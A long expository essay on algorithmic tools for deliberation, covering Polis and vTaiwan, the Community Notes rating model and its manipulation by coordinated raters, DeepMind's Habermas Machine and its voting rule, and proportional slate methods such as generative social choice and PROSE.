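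The government later created a new category of taxi that could take bookings through an app and did not have to be yellow. This matched the wish for better taxis and fair rules that Polis had found in both camps, but it did not settle whether Uber could carry on as before. The camps disagreed on that question, and it was settled through a conflict between the government, parliament and the company. In late 2016 parliament raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport to 25 million Taiwan dollars, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017. It returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies.

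vTaiwan also used Polis to discuss Airbnb, online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. Its results never bound the government. Polis later became part of Join, an official participation platform to which half of Taiwan's citizens had subscribed by 2020, according to Small and colleagues. Elsewhere, more than 5,000 people joined Polis conversations that ran alongside Austria's climate assembly in 2022, and the AI company Anthropic used the platform to help draft principles for a language model.

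### Who draws the groups

Suppose most of the statements in the high-street conversation had been about rents. The software might then have divided the residents into 50 tenants and 50 homeowners, with drivers and cyclists spread evenly between them. If 34 people in each group agree that cars should keep full access, that statement scores 35/52 × 35/52 = 0.45. If 33 tenants and 32 homeowners support the delivery rule, it scores 34/52 × 33/52 = 0.41. Nobody has changed their vote, but full access now ranks first because the cyclists have lost the protection of being counted as a separate group.

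Organisers can influence the groups by choosing which statements to supply and which to remove. In the conversations Gelauff studied, organisers had prepared a median of 23 statements before voting began. Across 112 of these conversations, they rejected 45 percent of the statements participants submitted, although the share was much lower in a typical conversation than in some of the largest.

Polis always looks for at least two groups, even if the participants are not really divided, and it reported exactly two in about three quarters of conversations. Each new calculation also starts from the previous result, so the groups can depend on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the participants using only the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither the original number nor the new one is necessarily right, but a finding that "the public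 divides into two camps" is partly a result of how the software works.

Most entries in the vote table are also usually guesses. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant voted on only 15 percent of those available. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that filling the gaps attributes views to people who never expressed them. Grossi adds that principal component analysis was not designed for votes of this kind, and that how to group participants fairly is an open problem. Chooi and colleagues point out that bridging protects only the groups the system has identified, whereas their own approach, based on the proportional veto core, gives guarantees to every possible coalition.

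The developers reply that participants can raise points the organisers never thought of, which fixed survey questions don't allow. They admit that moderation can introduce bias and that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators". The code is open, and organisers can publish the votes, so outsiders can at least try other groupings. Gelauff recommends that organisers do this themselves after voting ends.

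### The pull towards bland statements

If 68 drivers and 29 cyclists agree that the high street should be safe, that statement scores 0.90 and goes to the top of the list, but the council learns nothing from it about cars or deliveries. The formula measures only how widely people accept a statement, and people easily accept vague ones.

Polis strengthens this tendency by showing statements that have already won agreement more often, so that new and popular ideas reach more people. After ten votes, a statement that everybody supported is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everybody opposed, other things being equal. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. Of the statements with at least ten votes, 82 percent drew more agreement than disagreement, though Gelauff can't say how much of this comes from the display order and how much from the way people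 write.

Small and colleagues can cite the Uber conversation, where the demand for liability insurance was specific and cost somebody money. They also present Polis as a map for later stages of decision-making, not as a way to make the decision. They say it works poorly for ranking rival options, such as colours for a bike shed, and needs at least dozens of participants. It would therefore be little help to three neighbours choosing between a garden, a workshop and a car park.

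### The rating model behind Community Notes

X's Community Notes has to decide whether to show each note under a post. Volunteers write the notes, which add context to posts they consider misleading and usually link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The program began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Meta adopted X's published algorithm in 2025.

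Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described the original method in *Birdwatch* (2022). For each rater *u* and note *n*, the model predicts

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a general baseline and iᵤ shows how lenient the rater is. The viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note's intercept, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The software chooses these numbers to match the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. It learns viewpoints from whatever best accounts for differences in how people rate, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, and doesn't ask anyone about their politics.

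A note can appear if its intercept is at least 0.40 and it passes several other checks. If the intercept is −0.08 or lower, the note counts as not helpful. Notes in between have the status "needs more ratings".

To see why support from one side isn't enough, suppose that 900 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 100 have a viewpoint of −1. All are equally lenient, the baseline is 0.2, and we ignore the penalties for now:

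| | Helpful, camp of 900 | Helpful, camp of 100 | Overall | Intercept | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Bridging note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 | 0 |

For the one-sided note, the large camp's ratings require 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and the small camp's require 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, so the intercept iₙ is 0.3. This note fails with 90 percent support, while the bridging note passes with 70 percent. Making the large camp larger would not change either intercept.

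The penalties matter if the small camp hasn't rated the one-sided note, because the ratings then show only that the intercept and the viewpoint add up to 0.8. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model puts about 0.67 into the viewpoint and only 0.13 into the intercept. To get a high intercept, the note also needs helpful ratings from people who usually disagree with its supporters.

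*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) points out that in Community Notes, an extra favourable rating from somebody on a note's own side can lower the note's intercept, because the model then attributes more of the note's support to viewpoint. Community Notes therefore gives up a condition of Kenneth May's theorem on majority rule, that gaining a vote never hurts an option.

The single scale also limits which disagreements the system can bridge. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X keeps to one dimension to avoid fitting the model to chance patterns. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by Stanford researchers and members of X's team, adds that extra dimensions might pick up differences in taste, such as whether people like humour in a note. The one dimension usually corresponds to political orientation, so the system does not treat a religious or regional minority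 as a separate group if its members are spread along that dimension.

### What the notes achieve

The notes that appear are mostly good, at least on the subjects researchers have checked. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Other studies found that a note reduces resharing of a misleading post by 45 to 62 percent.

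But notes have usually arrived after a post has drawn about 80 percent of its engagement. Even if a note halves the rest, it prevents only about a tenth of the total. This may explain why a study of the program's gradual introduction found little reduction in overall engagement with misinformation.

X publishes only about 9 percent of its notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta publishes 6 percent. In data from January 2025, raters had found only 4 percent of X's notes unhelpful, while 88 percent still needed more ratings. Some of these notes were surely poor or unnecessary, but many had stopped receiving ratings. The model treats each note as if it began with about nine ratings of zero, so a note whose ratings average 0.5 above what the model would otherwise expect needs 36 of them to reach the publication threshold of 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed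 every test except this threshold. A third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Of the older notes in this group, 44 percent received no further eligible ratings after their first day.

In November 2025 X added a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings. A public comment to Meta's Oversight Board (2025) attributes the change to criticism that notes were too slow. Laprevotte proposes going further and publishing any note that passes some safeguards and has ratings at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X has already published. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 X published. X sometimes asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes, and 86 percent of their ratings on the added notes were favourable, compared with 91 percent on the notes X published.

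More speed would not help where one camp refuses to accept a correction. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the count against a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press, the state governor and law enforcement disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none passed the rating process. *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), an AFP report carried by the broadcaster eNCA, describes a study that found the same for the vast majority of false claims about the US midterm elections. DiResta still supports the consensus requirement, because people who distrust professional fact-checkers may believe a correction that their own side has approved. The requirement has a similar drawback to a unanimity rule, in that when the camps can't agree, the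 post stays up without a note, to its author's benefit.

### Coordinated raters

People can also organise to keep a note from appearing. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers that asked them to mark down a note correcting a post by the channel's owner. The note had earned helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about a day. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and one other.

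Coordination can also have the opposite effect. Selvam and colleagues found that a small number of coordinated raters could make at least the core model score some weak notes as if both sides supported them.

X's designers reply that other checks supplement the core model. Their software looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often, checks whether a note would still pass without the most active raters, and requires a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side. After this research, X also began to compare a note's overall score with its score among contributors whom X had asked to rate it. If the two differ too much, the note does not appear. This is a sensible defence, because people who want to push a particular note can't choose whom X asks. It also uses an old method, random sampling, to check the volunteers' ratings.

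### Notes written by AI

Since July 2025, X has let outside developers submit AI-written notes. According to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight AI bots now write half of X's notes. DiResta reports that X itself runs the six dominant ones.

Human raters still decide whether AI-written notes appear, and X's team cites this in defence of using AI writers, in a paper summarised in fg-zettelkasten's *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (2026). The team's main concern is that too many AI-written notes could use up the limited time volunteers have for rating. X therefore tests AI writers before admitting them and gives larger quotas to those whose notes succeed more often. The AI writer that X has released also uses trained models to pick posts worth correcting and to discard weak drafts.

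Another project uses AI to write the bridging statement itself. Soham De and colleagues, including a member of X's team, use a language model to combine existing notes on a post into "supernotes" and a second model to predict how helpful raters would find them. They can then discard drafts with low predicted ratings before anyone votes on them.

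## AI mediators that draft a shared statement

The supernotes project chooses among machine-written texts by predicting how people will rate them. Researchers at Google DeepMind use a similar method to help small groups answer political questions. Their AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, uses language models to read members' opinions and draft a statement for the group to endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist of agreement through reasoned debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 people in Britain, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

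### From private opinions to a group statement

A group usually has five members, who take part online and never talk to one another. They spend about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. The machine drafts several group statements. The members rank them, and the winner goes back to the group.
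3. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
4. The machine drafts revised statements, using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The members rank these too.
5. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Human mediators sometimes work in much the same way, meeting each side in private before they make a proposal. They call this caucus mediation.

For each statement the machine shows the members, a language model first writes a new set of 16 candidates. A second, smaller model uses each member's opinion and any critique to predict how that member would rank all 16. The machine then combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule and keeps only the winner.

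This is a simulated election, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* It has candidates, ballots and a counting rule, but a model fills in the ballots. The members themselves then vote on the statements they are shown, and the same rule counts their rankings. The Habermas Machine therefore still relies on voting, with several elections for each question, most of which the members don't see. The researchers tested versions of the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to members' endorsement.

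Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the larger one on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. They trained the smaller one on earlier participants' rankings, which they split into pairs. It gives each statement *s* a score *r* for a particular person, and the chance that this person prefers *s* to another statement *t* is

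P(s over t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(s) − r(t))).

If one statement scores a point higher than another, the model expects the person to prefer it 73 percent of the time.

A wrong prediction has the same effect as a miscounted ballot. The 2026 paper warns that language models may make more of these errors for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. It suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. The experiments did not include this step, although members could still reject a poor statement in the real vote.

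### The Schulze rule and near-identical drafts

The machine counts rankings by the Schulze rule, which the German voting theorist Markus Schulze designed to find a winner even when there is a majority cycle. Suppose that seven people rank three drafts:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Draft A beats B 5–2, B beats C 5–2, and C beats A 4–3. The Schulze rule compares two drafts by the strongest chain of majority wins from each to the other, where a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest win. The chain from A to C through B has strength 5, while C's direct win over A has strength 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct win has strength 5 and the chain from B to A through C has strength 4. A therefore wins.

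A language model that writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions will probably produce some that are nearly the same. Many voting rules handle near-duplicates badly. If the seven people each named their favourite, A would win with three votes. But if there were two versions of A and its supporters split 2–1 between them, the more popular version would tie with B and C on two votes each.

The Schulze rule avoids this problem because it is independent of clones, which are options that everyone ranks next to one another. Roughly, this means that replacing an option with a set of clones doesn't change how the group ranks the other options, or whether they rank above or below the clones. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) gives the formal definition. In the example, both versions of A would beat B 5–2 and lose to C 4–3, just as A did, so one of the two would win.

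Members may have to take the Schulze rule's independence of clones on trust. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that two other voting rules have this property in a mathematically defined "obvious" form, and that the Schulze rule does not.

The Schulze rule does not satisfy Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the language model had never written draft B, C would beat A 4–3, even though nobody's opinion of A or C would have changed. In the Habermas Machine, B could be one of the 15 candidates that members never see, yet it may still affect which statement they receive.

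The Schulze rule also favors majorities, because a draft that beats every other draft in pairwise comparisons always wins. If the model predicts that three of five members will rank the same draft first, that draft wins the simulated election however much the other two dislike it. The minority is protected only if the drafts themselves take account of its views, and the researchers took no specific steps to make the 16 candidates represent a range of views. Other researchers propose replacing the Schulze rule with one based on the proportional veto core.

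### Adding up approval instead of counting rankings

An earlier system from the same laboratory did not use a voting rule. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had a language model write 16 candidates. A second model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each one, and the system combined these scores. The researchers compared several ways of doing so, which differ in how much weight they give to the least satisfied members. If *u₁* to *uₙ* are the members' scores, the formula is

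W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)).

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average, which utilitarians would maximise. As α grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters, as in the rule based on Rawls's difference principle. When α is 1, the formula is replaced by the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. Suppose the model predicts these scores for two drafts:

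| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dana | Emil | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft P | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Draft Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule chooses P, which four people like and Emil hates. The other two choose Q.

In the experiment, the choice of rule made no reliable difference to members' average agreement with the statements or to the lowest agreement in the group. Perhaps the 16 candidates seldom presented a choice as stark as the one between P and Q. The result suggests that changing the rule may do little if the drafts are much alike, though it doesn't show that the rule never matters.

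More than 70 percent of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a language model that had only received instructions. They preferred them to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers left out some members' opinions without telling them, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. This is good evidence that the statements drew on what people had written and were not just pleasant generalities.

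Adding up scores requires comparing how strongly different people feel, a comparison that Tessler and colleagues (2026) call questionable. The Habermas Machine avoids this by using only rankings.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement of theirs that the group preferred to the machine's. Members chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent.

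The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105, and length affected the ratings. But members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. So the machine's advantage seems to have come more from good writing than from greater fairness.

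In the main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time, possibly only because they had put effort into their critiques. To check this, the researchers asked another 50 groups to write critiques and then compare statements written with the critiques to statements written without them. Members ranked those written with their critiques higher.

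The discussions also changed some people's views. Before and after each session, participants rated their agreement with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. Across three sets of participants, totaling 1,692 people, group agreement rose by about eight points on average. One member of a five-person group switching from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In one of the three sets, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

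Members seem to have changed their minds because of the mediation, not just because they learned what others thought. In a further 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. The mediator may not need to be a machine, though, because members' views converged to a similar extent in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it supports their suggestion that the effect comes from caucus mediation in general.

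The researchers also measured how much the statements reflected minority opinions. They used a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and placed each opinion and group statement on a line running from a text that rejects the position to one that accepts it. The minority made up 29 percent of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. A likely explanation is that the first statement suits the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

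This result is encouraging, but the measure is rough. Where people's opinions fell on the line accounted for only 41 percent of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed. A single line also can't show whether a statement includes the point a member cared about most. Although the revised statements gave the minority extra weight, people's views shifted more often toward the majority. In the three main sets of participants, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

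The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits members for such bodies, found 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023, in small groups that all discussed the same nine questions. Group agreement rose again. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinion across the groups had moved in the same direction:

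| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two and weaker for the others. Views on Brexit did not move at all.

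If many separate groups move the same way, they may have found the better arguments, or the model that wrote all their statements may have influenced them. The researchers tested for the model's influence by checking whether groups whose statements leaned further towards a position were more likely to adopt it, and found no reliable link. This makes a crude political slant less likely, but the test measured only which side a statement took, so it would miss a model that writes more persuasively for one side. The assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage, so participants could learn only from the group statements and their own reflection.

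### Professional mediators, newer models and larger groups

The human mediators in the comparison were ordinary participants new to the job, which makes the machine's result less impressive. Neither they nor the machine revised statements in response to critiques in that experiment, so the comparison was fair, but it covers only the first draft. A professional who could question the members and revise the statement might well do better. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine writes a statement in seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

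All the participants lived in Britain and discussed British issues. The researchers see no reason why the results should be specific to Britain, but they did not test the machine elsewhere. They also removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, so the experiments provide little evidence about the most bitter disputes.

Today's language models are far ahead of Chinchilla and would probably write better drafts, but predicting people's rankings more accurately may be harder. The specially trained system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given instructions but no special training. This shows that general ability was not enough at the time and that training on real people's rankings helped. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now out of date too, so the comparison doesn't show how a current model would perform.

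*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that uses language models as mediators in live arguments. Two people act out a dispute between a buyer and a seller. Each divides 100 points among the issues to show what matters most to them, and earns a bonus for getting it. A mediator, either a person or a language model, sees both sets of points and decides when to step in and what to say. This tests skills that the Habermas Machine's task doesn't require, such as calming people down and spotting possible trades. But the human mediators are again novices, so the experiment can't show how a model compares with a professional.

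Tessler and colleagues hope the machine could ease Fishkin's trilemma by letting thousands of people deliberate on equal terms. A current language model can take in thousands of opinions at once, but it would be hard to check whether its summary was accurate. A system that seeks the widest endorsement from so many people may also produce something short and bland, as Polis tends to.

One proposed solution is to work in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and an AI mediator would draft a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make the process easier to check, but working in stages creates a new risk for minorities. If two people at every table share a concern and each table's statement omits it, a concern held by 200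 people never reaches the second stage.

Governments are still far from using AI to draft shared statements. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a 2026 study with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, examined 50 uses of AI in public consultation across 22 countries. It found that most adoption is improvised or experimental, with local governments in the lead. The most common uses are analysing what people have written, answering their questions and translating.

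### Does endorsing a text count as agreement?

Several critics accept the experimental results but doubt that they show successful deliberation. Flechtner argues that a text can be popular because members have worked through their differences or because the machine has found wording that nobody minds. The rankings look the same in both cases, so Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, and suggests measuring something like the Deliberative Reason Index before and after, to see whether members' preferences now match their concerns better. Flechtner's own experiments used groups of language models, so they don't show which explanation is right for people.

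The philosopher Alessandro Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can help deliberation but has doubts about the kind of agreement AI mediators produce. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe points out that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as something deliberation should be organised to produce. On this reading, a machine named after Habermas is designed to maximise endorsement, which he did not recommend.

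Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that members may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they still disagree. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it makes the endorsement figures harder to interpret, because a person who approves of a text as a fair record of a disagreement has not moved closer to the other side. The rise in group agreement is better evidence that people changed their minds, since participants rated the position itself and not the machine's text.

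*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects that the Habermas Machine gives people a secondary role. This is partly unfair, because members write the opinions, criticise the drafts and choose the winner. But they can't question one another. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, a chair can't declare rough consensus until the group has considered and answered an objection. The Habermas Machine can add a sentence about the objection to its next draft without anyone having to answer it. Members also lose the chance to build trust by talking, as the 2026 paper concedes, although they may write more frankly when nobody is watching.

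An example from Bakker and colleagues shows how much wording can matter. Three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One was in favour, because slower driving reduces pollution, saves fuel and prevents deaths. The other two thought most limits were fine, though one of them wanted lower limits and better enforcement in built-up areas. The system wrote that current limits are appropriate, that the police should enforce them more strictly near places such as schools, and that people need more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The statement includes the first person's reasons but replaces the demand for lower limits with a call for education. That person might see this as a sensible compromise, or might sign the statement without noticing how little of the original proposal is left.

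Skilful wording can mislead people, but it can also help them express their views. In two thirds of the discussions, participants in the Habermas Machine experiments said afterwards that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. Most people find it hard to put a political opinion into 65 words, and a good draft may express what they meant more clearly. It may also replace what they meant with something that reads better, and participants' answers can't show which has happened.

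Zaghouani proposes several safeguards. Each draft would include a line listing the conflicts it leaves unresolved. The system would link every clause to the opinions behind it, and test these links by removing an opinion and checking whether the clause changes. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresents them, and they would have to approve the final text. These ideas are sensible, particularly the line about conflicts, which would have helped the person who wanted lower speed limits. But they still need testing, and a statement that lists disagreements may well receive less support.

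Since the machine works from what participants write, people can also try to steer its drafts by writing strategically.

### When the result goes against someone

Even a popular statement leaves some members of a group dissatisfied, and the group needs them to accept the outcome. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied it with 181 American workers, who voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers then told every participant that the decision had gone against their vote.

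The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI interview, a chart of other people, both or neither. In the interview, which came first, participants talked with an AI for 45 minutes about their lives and their opinions on work. The chart placed other people according to how likely they were to support the proposal. Participants who saw the chart had to open the profiles of three people with different views, where they could hear recorded excerpts from those people's interviews.

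People who saw the chart reported more trust in the decisions and a better understanding of them, by 0.71 and 0.77 standard deviations, which are large effects for an experiment of this kind. They were somewhat more willing to abide by the decisions, though the evidence for this was weaker. Their support for the policies themselves hardly changed. The AI interview made people feel more heard but had little effect on most other measures. The chart raised trust less among people who had done the interview. The researchers suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when they lost.

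Reading other people's opinions did not bring groups closer together in the DeepMind experiments, but Fulay and colleagues found that hearing from other people can help participants accept a decision even when it doesn't change their minds. Caucus mediation may lack this benefit. The Fulay study did not involve AI-written statements, so it can't show whether people on the losing side would accept one. Still, a group could use a machine to draft its statement and also let members hear one another.

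People can place this kind of trust in a decision that does not deserve it. The researchers had fixed every outcome in advance and chosen the people on the chart so that their average support matched the outcome. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but decided the process was genuine after hearing a recording of their own voice.

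## Fairness guarantees for statements written by AI

People who endorse an AI-written draft can't tell whether another draft would have represented their views better. If the options were a fixed list, they could compare the winner with each of the others. But a language model can write an unlimited number of drafts, so nobody can rank them all.

### Fairness with a perfect model

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues split the problem in two. They first prove that a procedure is fair if a language model answers two kinds of question perfectly, and then test how well a real model answers them. They call the questions queries:

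- A discriminative query asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular text.
- A generative query names a set of people and a number *r*, and asks which of all possible texts has the highest *r*th-best rating among them.

If *r* is the number of people in the set, the answer is the text whose lowest rating from anyone in the set is as high as possible. If *r* is 1, the answer can be one person's ideal text, however much the others dislike it.

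The researchers use these queries to write a slate, a short list of statements chosen so that together they represent the range of opinion. Their test of fairness is balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, the organisers assign each person to one statement, so that every statement represents *n*/*k* people, give or take rounding. A group has a valid complaint if

- it has at least *n*/*k* members;
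- all of them would give some possible text, on the slate or not, a rating of at least θ;
- all of them rate their assigned statement below θ.

The slate passes if some balanced assignment leaves no group with a valid complaint. Without the balance requirement, a small group could get too many of the statements. Suppose two thirds of the people want a garden and one third want a car park. A slate with one statement for the garden and two for the car park would give everybody a statement they like. But in a balanced assignment, the garden statement can represent only a third of the people, so the other garden supporters can demand a second one.

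Suppose six neighbours want a slate of three statements about the vacant plot. To keep the example small, there are only four possible texts, which they would rate from 0 to 6 like this:

| | Public garden | Owners' garden | Car park | "The plot should benefit everyone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dana | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Emil | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
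| Farah | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Each statement has to represent two people, so the procedure repeatedly picks the text with the highest second-best rating:

1. The public garden's second-best rating is 6, and no other text does better than 5. The procedure adds it to the slate and removes Ana and Ben, who are now represented.
2. Among the remaining four, the owners' garden has a second-best rating of 5, ahead of the car park with 4. The procedure adds it and removes Dana and Emil.
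3. For Chloe and Farah, the car park's second-best rating of 4 beats the vague text's 3.

Nobody objects to the vague statement, so a bridging system would probably rank it highly. This slate never includes it because each pair of neighbours can have a more specific one.

The proof that this always works starts with any group that is large enough to deserve a statement and whose members would all rate some text at θ or higher. At the start of the first round in which the procedure removes one of them, the whole group is still present, so there is a text that at least *n*/*k* of the remaining people rate θ or higher. The procedure picks the best text by this measure, so everyone it removes in that round rates their statement at least θ. At least one member of the group therefore has no complaint, so the group as a whole has none.

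This guarantee applies to only one member of each group, and a stronger one can be impossible to meet. Under a stronger one, a complaint might be valid whenever every member of a large enough group preferred the same other text, without a common threshold. Suppose six people live on two separate streets, three on each, and three statements are allowed in total. Each street has its own plot, and its residents have the same cycle of preferences as the original three neighbours. One street gets at most one statement. Condorcet's paradox then arises without any vote, because whichever plan that statement backs, two of the street's three residents prefer another and so have a valid complaint. If it backs the garden, for example, two of them would rather have the car park.

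The threshold θ avoids this by comparing ratings between people. As with median grading, "excellent" must mean roughly the same to Ana as to Ben, but it doesn't matter how much better "excellent" is than "good".

A large population creates a different problem, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If each generative query can cover only an eighth of the population, the number of queries needed grows exponentially in the worst case. That case involves an unusual population in which every small group has a text that nobody else likes. If opinions have more structure, the procedure can use random samples of people, and the required sample size does not grow with the population.

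### A trial on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion. Participants answered open questions, summed up their position in three sentences and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6).

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that newer models have since surpassed. To test the discriminative query, they hid one of a person's ratings and had the model predict it from the rest of that person's answers. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87 percent of the time.

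The generative query was harder because GPT-4o could write a good joint statement for a given set of people but was poor at finding people who might agree. The researchers therefore used a clustering method to form the groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

Of the five statements on the final slate, three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access to it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each one to maximize the average rating. Fifty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently". Only one person chose a rating below "well", the midpoint of the scale.

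These scores are high, partly because the researchers assigned the statements after seeing the ratings. It is less clear how much the procedure contributed. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the participants' answers and asked for five representative statements, 78 people in the fresh sample rated their assigned statement in the top two categories, compared with 84 for the researchers' own slate. The researchers then used each slate's statements to look for complaints against the other. A valid complaint needed 20 people, but the largest groups they found had five members against their own slate and nine against the direct one. The trial is good evidence that five statements can cover most American opinion on abortion, but weak evidence that the guarantee made the slate better.

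### PROSE and the price of wrong predictions

Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia developed the method further in their 2025 paper *Generative Social Choice*. Their system, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), works from any text people have written and doesn't need them to rate examples. Its users limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements, and each group controls a share of the words in proportion to its size. If nine of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so the nine should get nine tenths of the words.

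The researchers also derived a weaker guarantee for when the model makes mistakes. Let β be the largest error in any predicted rating, and δ the most by which the model's own texts can fall short of the requested rating. If all members of a group would rate some possible text at θ, the guarantee is only that at least one of them gets a statement worth at least θ − (2β + δ) to them. The group may also need to be larger by a factor of 1/(γμ), where γ is the share of possible supporters that the model's texts are sure to reach, and μ accounts for the model's tendency to write less than the word limit permits.

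Suppose everyone in a large enough group would rate some text at 6. If predictions can be wrong by one point and the model is otherwise perfect, the procedure guarantees one of them a statement they would rate 4. If predictions can be wrong by two points, the guaranteed rating falls to 2, which meant "moderately" in the abortion trial. The average error in that trial was just under one point, but β has to cover the worst error, which was surely larger. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no other procedure could guarantee better ratings from equally unreliable answers.

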